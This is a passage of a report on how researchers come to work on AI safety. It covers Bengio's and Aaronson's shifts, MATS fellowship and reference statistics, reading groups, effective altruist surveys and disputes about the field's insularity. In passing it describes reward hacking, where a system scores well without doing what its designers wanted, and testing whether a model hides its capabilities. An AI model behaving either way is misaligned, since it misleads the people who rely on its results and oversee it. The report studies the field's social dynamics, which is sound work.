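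Krueger could stand the looks because he was already convinced when he arrived. A lab-mate who half agreed with him saw the same looks and learned how people would react if he said so. When the head of the group posts a dismissal to everybody who depends on him for a reference, he makes speaking up riskier, even if he is happy to debate. Bengio seems to have been happy to debate. He wrote eleven replies to a master's student, and Krueger stayed on for a doctorate with Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville. An advisor who thinks a student is wrong about AI risk can evidently still train him. But Krueger is the student who stayed, and any students put off by the atmosphere would be much harder to find.

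### What changed Bengio's mind

In spring 2023 Bengio began warning publicly that AI could endanger humanity. He explained this change that summer in an essay on his website (Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*) and has discussed it since in interviews. He attributes different parts of the change to other people, his own reasoning and the arrival of ChatGPT.

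Bengio most clearly credits Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In 2019 Bengio read and evaluated an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, in which Russell argues that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control if their goals differ from ours. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy large benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines so unlike existing ones. He was glad that some people studied the problem, and he carried on with his own work, trying to give neural networks the capacity for deliberate reasoning.

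When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. When GPT-4 followed, he saw clear progress in reasoning too, apparently without any new principle behind it. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might supply the reasoning these systems still lacked, so he concluded that human-level AI could not be very far off. He changed his estimate from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

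Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told Lovely that Russell's book had made him see that safety was a hard problem, and that once his forecast changed, the rest was "one plus one equals two": we don't know how to make AI safe, and it may arrive in five years. He had held the first premise, at least loosely, since 2019, but it had not affected what he worked on. He came to accept the second because of ChatGPT. His conclusion needed both premises, so the credit can't be divided between Russell and ChatGPT.

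Bengio's essay mentions Krueger only among the fifteen people thanked at the end. When Lovely asked how people in the field used to regard the danger, Bengio brought up Krueger unprompted. He said his student had been very concerned about these questions but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". The eleven emails show that he paid some attention, so he probably meant that he had never taken the possibility seriously enough to act on it. The timing also suggests that Krueger was not the immediate cause. A few months with a chatbot changed the direction of Bengio's research, which years of argument from a student he saw regularly had not done. Krueger may still have sped up the later change by making sure that Bengio knew the arguments and knew at least one person who could point him to the literature. Bengio has not said so, and it would be hard to check.

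He thinks the earlier arguments failed for psychological reasons. In the essay he writes that it is painful for a researcher to consider that his life's work might be destructive, and that people look for reassuring arguments instead. In January 2026 he called this motivated cognition, meaning that people keep out thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are (Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He said he got past it by thinking about whether his children would have a future. The 2023 essay has a similar passage about a grandchild who was then 20 months old. Neither the children nor the grandchild argued with him about AI, so this isn't social influence in the usual sense, but it suggests that ties outside the profession can determine how seriously a researcher takes an argument.

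If Bengio is right about motivated cognition, an advisor is one of the hardest people for a student to persuade, because a senior researcher has more past work to regret than a junior one and the student has little standing. But recollections like his are not very reliable. Before 2022 he also thought the danger was remote, which is a respectable reason not to change course and, if he believed it in good faith, needs no psychological explanation.

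Bengio had clearly changed his research as well as his views by June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation for technical safety research. According to Goldman, Bengio's team is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own. Safety projects are now the natural ones for him to offer a new student. Krueger initiated the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Hinton and Bengio were its first signatories.

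### An advisor who followed his student

Scott Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In June 2022 he announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In the announcement, *OpenAI!*, he is unusually frank about how this happened.

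Several readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and answered that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was serious.

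Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano played a part in his decision to work on AI safety. As an undergraduate at MIT, Christiano wrote a course project that became a joint paper with Aaronson on quantum money. He worked on AI safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, Aaronson's own former advisor. He then gave up quantum computing, helped to start OpenAI's safety group, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Aaronson wrote that students traditionally follow their professors but that he was "following in the footsteps of my student", and he thanked Christiano for guidance and encouragement.

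Christiano's papers probably mattered more than his encouragement. In a scheme called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. The idea resembles the interactive proofs of complexity theory, in which a limited verifier questions a far more powerful prover. By bringing such ideas into safety research, Christiano had created the kind of question that Aaronson said he needed. When a reader asked whether 41 was too old to start, Aaronson replied that he would be doing the same kind of theory as before in a new domain.

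Those papers were public, though, and Aaronson could have read them even if Christiano had never been his student. They had also learned from some of the same people and liked the same sort of problem, so they might have come to work in the same area of AI safety without having met. If Aaronson's teaching contributed to Christiano's interest in complexity theory, Aaronson also unknowingly helped create the work that later attracted him.

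Aaronson had known about the AI risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance, because he could not see what anyone should do about the risk so early. By 2022 he had become optimistic about making progress. He credited this partly to people like Christiano but more to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which made it seem prudent to worry about human-level AI and gave researchers something to test their ideas on.

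He also admitted to waiting until the subject was respectable enough to defend. He reasoned that hardly any research programmes have succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists, so the best time to join a fringe subject is when one can see how it will become mainstream. He conceded that this reasoning might be self-serving. He is a clear example of a researcher who considers his colleagues' likely opinion before choosing a subject, even though none of them has tried to persuade him.

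It is doubtful whether Aaronson switched to AI safety. He kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre, called that field his main intellectual love, and planned to return to it after a year. His leave lasted longer than planned. In January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024), a student publication, that he had been on leave "for a couple of years now". He had not trained neural networks for a living either, so he is at best adjacent to the machine learning researchers this report covers. His case does clearly show that famous people gain access differently. Leike wrote to him because of a blog comment, which doesn't happen to most people considering a career in alignment.

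### Learning the work from a mentor

Someone less well known has to learn the work and then convince an employer that they have. Papers and online courses teach much of the technical content, but they help less with what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which questions are promising and how large a project a small team can finish. Newcomers learn this by proposing ideas to an experienced researcher and hearing why most of them won't work.

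Fellowships arrange such contact for people who have no safety researcher nearby. At MATS, one of the largest, fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to its website. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants choose particular streams, each run by a mentor or group of mentors with a line of research, so mentors set topics just as advisors do. An established researcher can use a fellowship to try safety work before giving up a permanent job, if their employer will grant three months' leave.

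Mentors are scarce. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI safety organisations. The technical organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. The quality of guidance drops when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, and money doesn't quickly produce more senior researchers. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but a limit on headcount.

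This should favour experienced switchers over students. Someone who has run her own computer vision projects for eight years needs to learn a new literature, but she doesn't need anyone to teach her how to plan an experiment or when to abandon it. Engineers at the large AI companies have a second route. According to the same interviews, these companies fill the posts that build safety measures into products mostly from their existing staff, who already know the systems. An engineer on a capabilities team can also offer colleagues at the company as referees, which an outsider can't.

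MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and it held fewer interviews about policy posts than about technical ones. MATS also has a stake in the outcome. It raises money to supply mentors and references, and it concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Some interviewees were less flattering, though, and told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

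### Where fellows go

Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in the field. He told surprised readers that he had made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and asked them to treat it as a rough guide. It also leaves out fellows who don't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, who may well include those who gave up. Several of the nine programmes train people for policy or journalism. Even if the 80% is accurate, a comparison group would be needed to estimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

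A fellowship can also lead to capabilities research. Clay estimated that roughly 4.5% of alumni, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three who had completed the programme chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their current activity. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them described the job as alignment and pretraining. The third worked on start-ups meant to help safety. These numbers are small, but a mentor who introduces a fellow to people at an AI company can't control which team the fellow joins.

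In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They cited greater research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a reference from a mentor 21 times and one-to-one support from MATS staff 13 times. The 123 respondents gave at least 126 answers, so some named more than one benefit.

The page that reports this survey has no named author, and its written conclusions don't match its tables. According to the conclusions, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skill is the most frequent answer in the table. The employment figures are also hard to believe. According to the page, 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company. The two categories could overlap, because frontier companies have safety teams, but it is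 unlikely that all 18 had joined a frontier company.

The counts of benefits are more plausible, and they suggest that teaching matters at least as much as introductions. But alumni chose whether to respond, and those who had succeeded were probably more willing to. People also like to attribute success to skill. A fellow whose mentor privately praised her to an employer might never find out, and would then think she got the job because of her research.

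### What a reference is worth

Employers who can't take on someone who needs a lot of help want to know how a candidate works day to day. The people MATS interviewed put most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on the word of someone they trusted who had. This mattered more to them than credentials, interviews or even publications. A mentor knows who had the idea for a jointly written paper and who needed a lot of help in the final week, which readers can't tell from the paper.

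They had little use for ordinary academic letters, because, as one of them put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference is informative only if the referee would have written something different about a weaker candidate and the reader knows it. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a quarter of applicants are strong. A professor praises 90% of the strong ones and 80% of the rest. After reading his praise, an employer should think the applicant has a

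(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 27%

chance of being strong, hardly more than before. A safety researcher known for being hard to please praises 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others. Her praise raises the chance to 67%. An employer who relies on her is being sensible. But a strong applicant who has never worked with anyone like her can't get that letter, however good he is, and on paper he looks much like the weak ones.

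An established researcher who switches to AI safety may have referees who are respected in speech recognition or robotics, but the head of a safety team may never have heard of them or may not know how freely they give praise. A joint project with a safety researcher would then be useful for getting a reference as well as for the science.

Figures from the summer 2026 cohort of MATS give some idea of how much a referee in the field helps. About 2,200 people applied, and each could name up to two referees. A language model screened out clearly weak applicants, and the programme scored the rest with the help of another set of automated ratings. The best then applied to streams, whose mentors read the applications and ranked the people they wanted. Those near the top of a list, about 120 in all, received offers. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort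 the referees by where they worked, which gives the following comparison.

| Referee's place of work | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
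| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

This page also has no named author, and its summary again contradicts its table. The summary describes references from government and industry in general as a disadvantage, but in the table only references from industries other than AI were associated with a lower rate. The page also gives the number of applicants who reached the last stage as about 600, but then analyses 791 of them from one research track alone. The table is more trustworthy than the summary because its percentages at least match its counts.

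Applicants with a referee from a safety organisation were 2.7 times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those without. Part of that gap arises because MATS asked for references at the second stage, so people who dropped out early often had none. The group without a safety referee includes 412 applicants with no recorded referee at all, and mentors ranked 3 of them. Excluding those 412 raises the group's rate to 137 out of 1,541, or 8.9%, and lowers the ratio to 2.2.

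Even the rest of the gap can't be attributed to the letters alone. An applicant with a referee at a safety organisation has normally worked with someone there, and so has probably done some safety research, read the literature and found out which projects the mentors like. Mentors might have ranked the same people just as highly without the references. They did see the references before ranking anyone, so the letters could have swayed them, but this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the praise from the effect of the experience behind it.

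Having a safety referee is also a poor predictor of whether an applicant is ranked. Analysts often measure predictive value by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked ranked applicant scores higher on the predictor than a randomly picked unranked one, with a tie counting as half. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Among the 791 applicants who reached the last stage in the empirical track, the AUC for having a safety referee was 0.568, with a margin of error from 0.533 to 0.607. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares, so the share with a safety referee was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants than among unranked ones. When MATS added every other kind of referee and the number of references, the AUC rose only to 0.629.

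Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 (74%) had no referee from a safety organisation, although applicants with such a referee were more likely to be ranked. The second row of the table may be the most relevant to machine learning researchers considering a switch to safety, since they can usually name an academic in their own field. Applicants in that row were also ranked more often than the rest, by about four percentage points, but the 412 people without references lower the comparison group's rate here as well.

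A fellowship place is easier to give than a permanent post, because it ends after a few months and somebody else often pays. The hiring managers had more to lose from a mistake, and they said they relied heavily on personal knowledge. References may therefore count for more in hiring than they did in the fellowship's selection. If so, one of the main benefits of the 12-week fellowship is a referee whom the next employer already knows.

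## Reading groups and the effective altruist and rationalist communities

A researcher who has no colleague, advisor or mentor in AI safety can still join a reading group. Student societies, employers and online course providers run them, and most are easier to get into than a fellowship. Many organisers belong to the effective altruist or rationalist communities, so a researcher who comes to discuss a paper may soon meet people who can tell her about jobs.

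### From the first reading to a job application

Suppose Ines, the speech researcher, had signed up for an introductory course instead of waiting for a co-author to suggest a project. A typical course meets once a week for a month or two, often online. She would read for a couple of hours before each session, then discuss the material with half a dozen other participants and a facilitator, who may have taken the course a year earlier. Her group could easily include two computer science students, a software engineer, a civil servant and a physicist who is between jobs.

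Groups choose reading to suit their members. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student organisation that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Practising machine learning researchers might prefer *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which, according to Roytburg and Miller, turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical research agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Ines has probably seen a speech model do something similar, so she can judge the problem from experience.

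The weekly meeting gets Ines to finish papers she would otherwise abandon at the first doubtful step. If she thinks developers could simply switch off a misbehaving system, somebody in the group will know the usual reply, and she can say whether it convinces her. She also risks little by asking, because everyone there has given up an evening to talk about the same worry, whereas Krueger's lab-mates looked at him as if he were mad. Many courses end with a small project. The facilitator who reads hers also knows which fellowships are taking applications and which former participants now work on safety teams.

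The group's agreement can mislead her, though. Suppose eight people start the course, four worried about AI and four doubtful. If three of the doubters lose interest and stop coming, four of the remaining five are worried. The worried share has risen from 50% to 80% without anybody changing their mind, but Ines may think the arguments persuaded people.

People inside the field have worried about how such groups recruit. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. These were meant to recruit talented people, which gave organisers less reason to check whether their arguments were sound, and many organisers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. An experienced researcher would notice weak arguments that an undergraduate might miss, and if the facilitator can't answer her technical objection,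 she may wrongly conclude that nobody can. These groups are therefore probably better at starting students' careers than at changing established ones.

Organisers also argue that anyone who recruits two people like herself has doubled her impact. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and notes that if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research. The argument also assumes that neither recruit would have joined the field without her. If one of them would have, she has added only one researcher and given up her own research, so the field is no better off.

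### What happens to people who take a course

The non-profit BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. *Field Building Analysis*, an unsigned online summary, cites a BlueDot analysis for the claim that 37% of the courses' 2022 participants work full-time in AI safety. The figure is second-hand and, like the estimate for fellowship alumni, has no comparison group, so it can't show how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

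A provider with more good applicants than places could learn more about its course's effect by drawing lots. Suppose 300 suitable people apply for 100 places. Two years later, 37 of the 100 who got a place work in safety, and so do 50 of the 200 who didn't. The rate without the course is 25%, so the course raised it by 12 percentage points and accounts for about a third of the 37 careers. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 37%.) Even this comparison would measure only the effect of one course, because reading lists are public and some of the people who lost the draw would find another group.

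### Who got the credit in 2020

There is more detailed evidence on what brought people into this kind of work, but it is old. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of effective altruist projects, surveyed people involved or interested in longtermist work, which gives priority to the very long-run future. Reducing risks from AI is a large part of that work. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation, mostly to people whom the funder or its advisors knew and expected to do a great deal of good, and that 217 people responded. Rose thinks most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

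The survey asked respondents to list whatever, since their teenage years, had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four factors that mattered most. Rose could assign about 38% of the 867 answers to a particular organisation, person, written work, group or online forum. The widely quoted percentages describe only how credit was divided within that 38%, so the shares of all 867 answers are much smaller.

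| Influence | Share of the sorted answers | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% | 15% |
| Direct contact with specific people | 30% | 12% |
| Books, blog posts and other works | 15% | 6% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10% | 4% |

The other 62% of answers included medical school, a supportive family, a generally altruistic outlook, and vague ones such as "conversations with EAs", which named nobody. Vague answers with a clear link to effective altruism made up about 11% of all answers. If all of them referred to personal contact, its share would almost double, to 23%.

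Organisations are also hard to separate from the people in them. When a respondent named career coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose usually gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. In another part of the survey, the Centre for Effective Altruism got most of its credit for its conferences, which people attend largely to meet one another. The 40% for organisations therefore includes a good deal of personal contact.

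That other part of the survey asked respondents to rate a list of 34 influences. An influence earned one point if it had helped slightly, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, with matching deductions for harm. The ranking of local and student groups evidently depended on how the question was asked. They came first or tied for first when respondents had to think of influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when respondents rated the list. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named something from the list among their four most important factors, then left it out of their top three from the list in favour of something they had not mentioned before.

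University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit given to groups, and the four at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55%. However, groups and forums together received only 10 to 20% on most of the measures. Respondents were on average 20 when they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas. A roboticist who switches to AI safety at 35 is well past that age, but she may have gone to a few meetings as a student and remembered them when language models improved. If asked what had influenced her, she might mention only the language models.

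Rose acknowledges that the survey mostly records success stories, which can make a reading group look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 researchers visit a group, and 60 of them would have switched to safety without it. The group persuades 30 others to switch but irritates 25 of the 60 so much that they stay out of the field. A later survey of switchers would miss those 25. It would find 65 people, 30 of whom would truthfully say that they switched because of the group. The group would appear to be responsible for nearly half of the switches, although it had increased the total by only five.

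The rationalist community may have put some people off. Respondents were more often negative about organisations, writings and forums associated with it than about others, although several of these had also helped many people. Since even people who stayed had complaints, some of those who left probably did too.

Many respondents were students when they encountered the ideas, and some worked on other problems, so the percentages can't be applied to machine learning researchers who switched to AI safety. The finding that a person usually has several influences probably does apply to them. A respondent could credit a friend, a book and an employer, and the friend may have recommended the book.

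### Personal contact in the 2024 EA Survey

The 2024 EA Survey had a much broader sample, because anyone involved in effective altruism could answer it. Of the respondents, 17.9% said they first heard of the movement from a personal contact and 15.8% said 80,000 Hours. In a question that let respondents select everything that had been important for getting involved, 45% selected personal contact, up from about 30% between 2014 and 2020. More respondents, 59.2%, selected 80,000 Hours, but that figure falls to 53.2% when those who received the survey through 80,000 Hours are excluded.

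The two surveys counted differently, so the 45% doesn't show a larger effect than Open Philanthropy found. Respondents in 2024 ticked 3.73 factors on average, so personal contact received 0.45 / 3.73, or about 12%, of all the ticks. Its share of all the answers in 2020 was the same, but this is a coincidence, because the 2024 survey offered a list of influences connected with effective altruism, while Open Philanthropy's let people name other influences too, such as their mothers.

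Personal contact mattered to 60.9% of highly engaged respondents and to 26.5% of the less engaged. Friends may draw people further into the movement, but people already deeply involved also go to more events and make more friends there. The figures are even weaker evidence about machine learning researchers, because they concern joining a movement, and a researcher can start working on AI safety without joining one.

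### What alignment researchers thought their colleagues believed

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of people already in the field, run by the software company AE Studio. About 125 alignment researchers gave their own opinions and then guessed what the alignment community as a whole believed. Most were under 30, and about 40% had been involved for at least two years.

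Respondents knew which kinds of research their colleagues found promising but misjudged other opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also expected the community to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, but most respondents disagreed. They overestimated by about 2.5 times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as diligence and the ability to work with others.

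Such mistakes could easily affect someone who is thinking of switching. Suppose Ines asks a safety researcher what people in the field think, and he says that most of them expect AGI within five years and value brilliance above everything else. He believes this, but according to the survey he is wrong on both points. Ines may hurry into the field because she thinks AGI is close, or decide that she isn't clever enough for it. Talking to several researchers wouldn't correct the error if they all shared it, but asking each of them for their own forecast would.

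Respondents could also write comments, which Berg and colleagues summarised using a language model. They took the summary to mean that researchers saw the community as small, insular and too dependent on a few influential thinkers. This complaint came from insiders, so it can't be attributed to hostility, but the summary doesn't show how many people made it.

Nearly all the respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, so its results can't show what share of alignment researchers belong to the rationalist community. Someone who entered the field from a university laboratory and never reads the site had little chance of taking part. Interview studies can have a similar problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) warns that everyone approached for an interview already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

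### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Publication records include people who would never answer a survey on LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller used these records to study the separation between safety research and AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. They searched 102,329 conference papers for safety and ethics terms and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. They classified authors as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed according to the terms in their papers.

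The co-author network includes the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of the collaborations involving safety authors, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of those involving ethics authors were with other ethics authors. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. This is higher than either field's share because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field's share but only once in the overall total. If authors had chosen co-authors from the two fields at random, the overall share would have been about half.

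These three percentages are consistent only if every author counted belongs to just one of the two fields. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, had a mixed record, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned each to one field. If it left them out, the 83.1% excludes the authors most likely to work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. If Chen has written with Okafor, and Okafor with Silva, then Chen and Silva are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels among the same people. The separation is real, but most pairs weren't connected within five steps even with shuffled labels.

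They were especially concerned that so few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest coauthorship paths between the two fields. Shuffling the field labels only lowered the figure to 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics and arises because a few authors in the network have a great many coauthors.

The boundary between safety and the rest of machine learning matters more for switching, but the study can't measure it because it excluded papers outside safety and ethics. The study suggests that a researcher who enters through a safety group will meet few ethics specialists and may never hear a serious case for working on present harms instead. The reverse would be true for a researcher who enters through an ethics group.

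### The dispute over insularity

Close networks speed up entry for people who already belong to them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, explained why in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer. He can just message someone he knows, but a stranger who applies is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to investigate first. The hiring managers MATS interviewed also relied on personal knowledge, which saves employers time but delays equally able outsiders.

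The article also describes Bay Area safety researchers who have friends, partners and former colleagues at the frontier companies, and funders who live and work in the same few buildings as the researchers they pay. A newcomer who finds one good contact can meet many others within a month. But those contacts have probably read the same essays and talked to each other, so the fifth conversation may add much less than the first. Transformer is also part of this circle, as the article discloses, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

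Critics think the closeness affects what people in the field believe. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined forums, forecasts, prize competitions, career advice and research papers, all of which could easily reinforce one another. A forecast that AGI is near makes career advice more urgent, people follow the advice into research, and their papers inform the next forecast. Prize competitions are more open because outsiders can enter without knowing anybody, but judges from the community still decide what counts as a good answer.

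The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in computer science publications. The issue was therefore meant to be critical, which is no reason to dismiss its findings. Ahmed has since gone further. The description of a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, presents the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

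AE Studio's results give that phrase some support, because urgency could spread without new evidence in a group whose members each think the others expect AGI sooner than they do. But people may also feel urgency because they have all seen the same systems improve. Bengio, who did not come from these communities, shortened his forecast after using ChatGPT. An outside critic who sees only that safety researchers know each other and are worried can't tell which of these caused the worry.

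Defenders of the field's publishing habits mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who post on LessWrong get detailed comments within days. Speed is a good reason to publish early but a poor reason to publish only where friends will read the work, because a researcher can post a draft and still send it to a conference.

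A better defence is that people who cared about alignment used to have few colleagues to talk to outside their own circle, and could hardly have recruited reviewers from departments that thought the subject absurd. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". The circle itself then put outsiders off. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

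The part of the dispute most relevant to switching is where safety researchers publish. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. One was that they didn't know how to write such papers, and another was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A computer vision researcher who read only conference papers was not among those people and would have missed the work. A close network can therefore slow switching among the researchers its members most want to recruit, even while it speeds up entry for those members' friends.

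Networks also steer their recruits towards particular topics. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who studied language processing took the topic up because students wanted advisors and funders wanted people to fund. Like Aaronson, who was drawn in by his former student's work, these academics were responding to students' interest and didn't need to share anyone's view of the future.

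The field has also become broader. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews complaints that its ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism produced ideological homogeneity and excluded other perspectives. In response, according to the paper, safety research has come to include technical work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, including people and institutions as well as the model. This gives more machine learning researchers a safety topic close to their existing work. Hiring may not have become more open, though, since the same people could recruit their friends into a wider range of projects.

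### Whether newcomers still come this way

LessWrong seems to be a less common way into effective altruism than it once was. In the 2014 EA Survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of the movement there, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. Almost a quarter of the most recent members had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours, though many of them may still have discovered LessWrong afterwards. The longer-standing members include many of the researchers who now mentor and hire.

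The number of applicants has also grown, probably by more than such a small community could have introduced personally. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Most of the applicants whom MATS mentors ranked in summer 2026 had no referee from a safety organisation, which also suggests that many candidates now arrive without strong ties to the field. But most applicants are early in their careers, and a person without such a referee may still have spent a year in a university safety group.

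Among the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from 2020 to 2025, 9,634 authors had a pure safety record, and 8,401 of them appeared on only one paper. Most of these one-time authors presumably never moved to Berkeley or joined a reading group, and a single safety paper doesn't amount to a switch. These figures don't show what share of recent switchers came through the two communities. To measure that, a survey would have to find switchers through their publications instead of through LessWrong, and ask when they first met someone in either community and whether they had already decided to switch by then.

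Researchers who come to AI safety by another route may still soon depend on these networks for money. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities and individual researchers. Donors close to effective altruism also pay for much of the training in alignment research. A roboticist who decides to switch after reading the news, with no friends in the field, could find that her first grant application goes to people who have known each other for ten years.

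## The standing of safety work inside AI laboratories

A researcher at a large AI company can probably meet safety researchers at work, without a reading group or a grant. Her employer can affect whether she joins them even if nobody there talks to her about the risks of AI, because she can see who does safety work, how the company treats them and what happens to people who change teams.

### Respect, resources and a way back

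Researchers judge a subject partly by who works on it. If the designer of a company's best model moves to the safety team, colleagues may infer that its problems are hard and interesting. But joining the team looks like a demotion if most of its members couldn't get onto the main project.

To test whether a frontier model hides what it can do, a researcher needs access to the model and many chips to run it on. If safety researchers wait three weeks for chips that a product team gets in a day, they will finish fewer experiments and have less to show when they are considered for promotion. The company may also hold back a paper because the results are embarrassing or would help a competitor, and then the author loses the public credit she needs for her next job. A colleague who sees this happen could believe every argument about AI risk and still decide that she would achieve little on that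 team. Companies rarely publish promotion rates or computing budgets by team, so much of the evidence comes from people who resigned, who are more likely than those who stayed to have had bad experiences.

The rules for changing teams can decide the matter on their own. Suppose that Ines's company has a safety team and that staying in speech recognition is worth 5 to her each year (the numbers are invented). Safety work would be worth 8 a year if it suited her and 2 if it didn't, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it would. If she can't come back, five years in safety are worth on average

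5 × (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2) = 22,

which is less than the 25 she gets by staying. But if she can return to her old team after a year, a bad fit costs her only that year, and moving is worth

0.4 × (5 × 8) + 0.6 × (2 + 4 × 5) = 29.2.

She now moves to safety work, although her opinion of AI risk hasn't changed. But more than half of the people who tried safety work on these terms would go back, so a company that counted everyone who moved would overstate how many switched for good.

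### Irpan's reasons

Irpan moved to the safety team at Google DeepMind without changing employer, and his blog post about the move gives an unusually full list of reasons.

| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| After eight years he wanted a change, and he had been on the robotics team longer than any of his last three managers | Personal |
| He was curious whether he could change fields, and he could afford to fail | Personal |
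| He preferred reinforcement learning (training by reward), which imitation learning (training on examples) had largely displaced in robotics | Personal |
| He expected agents that do real work to arrive in software before they arrived in robots | The problem |
| He found it interesting to ask how to create agents that choose good actions | The problem |
| He doubted that current ways of supervising AI would work on superhuman systems | The problem |
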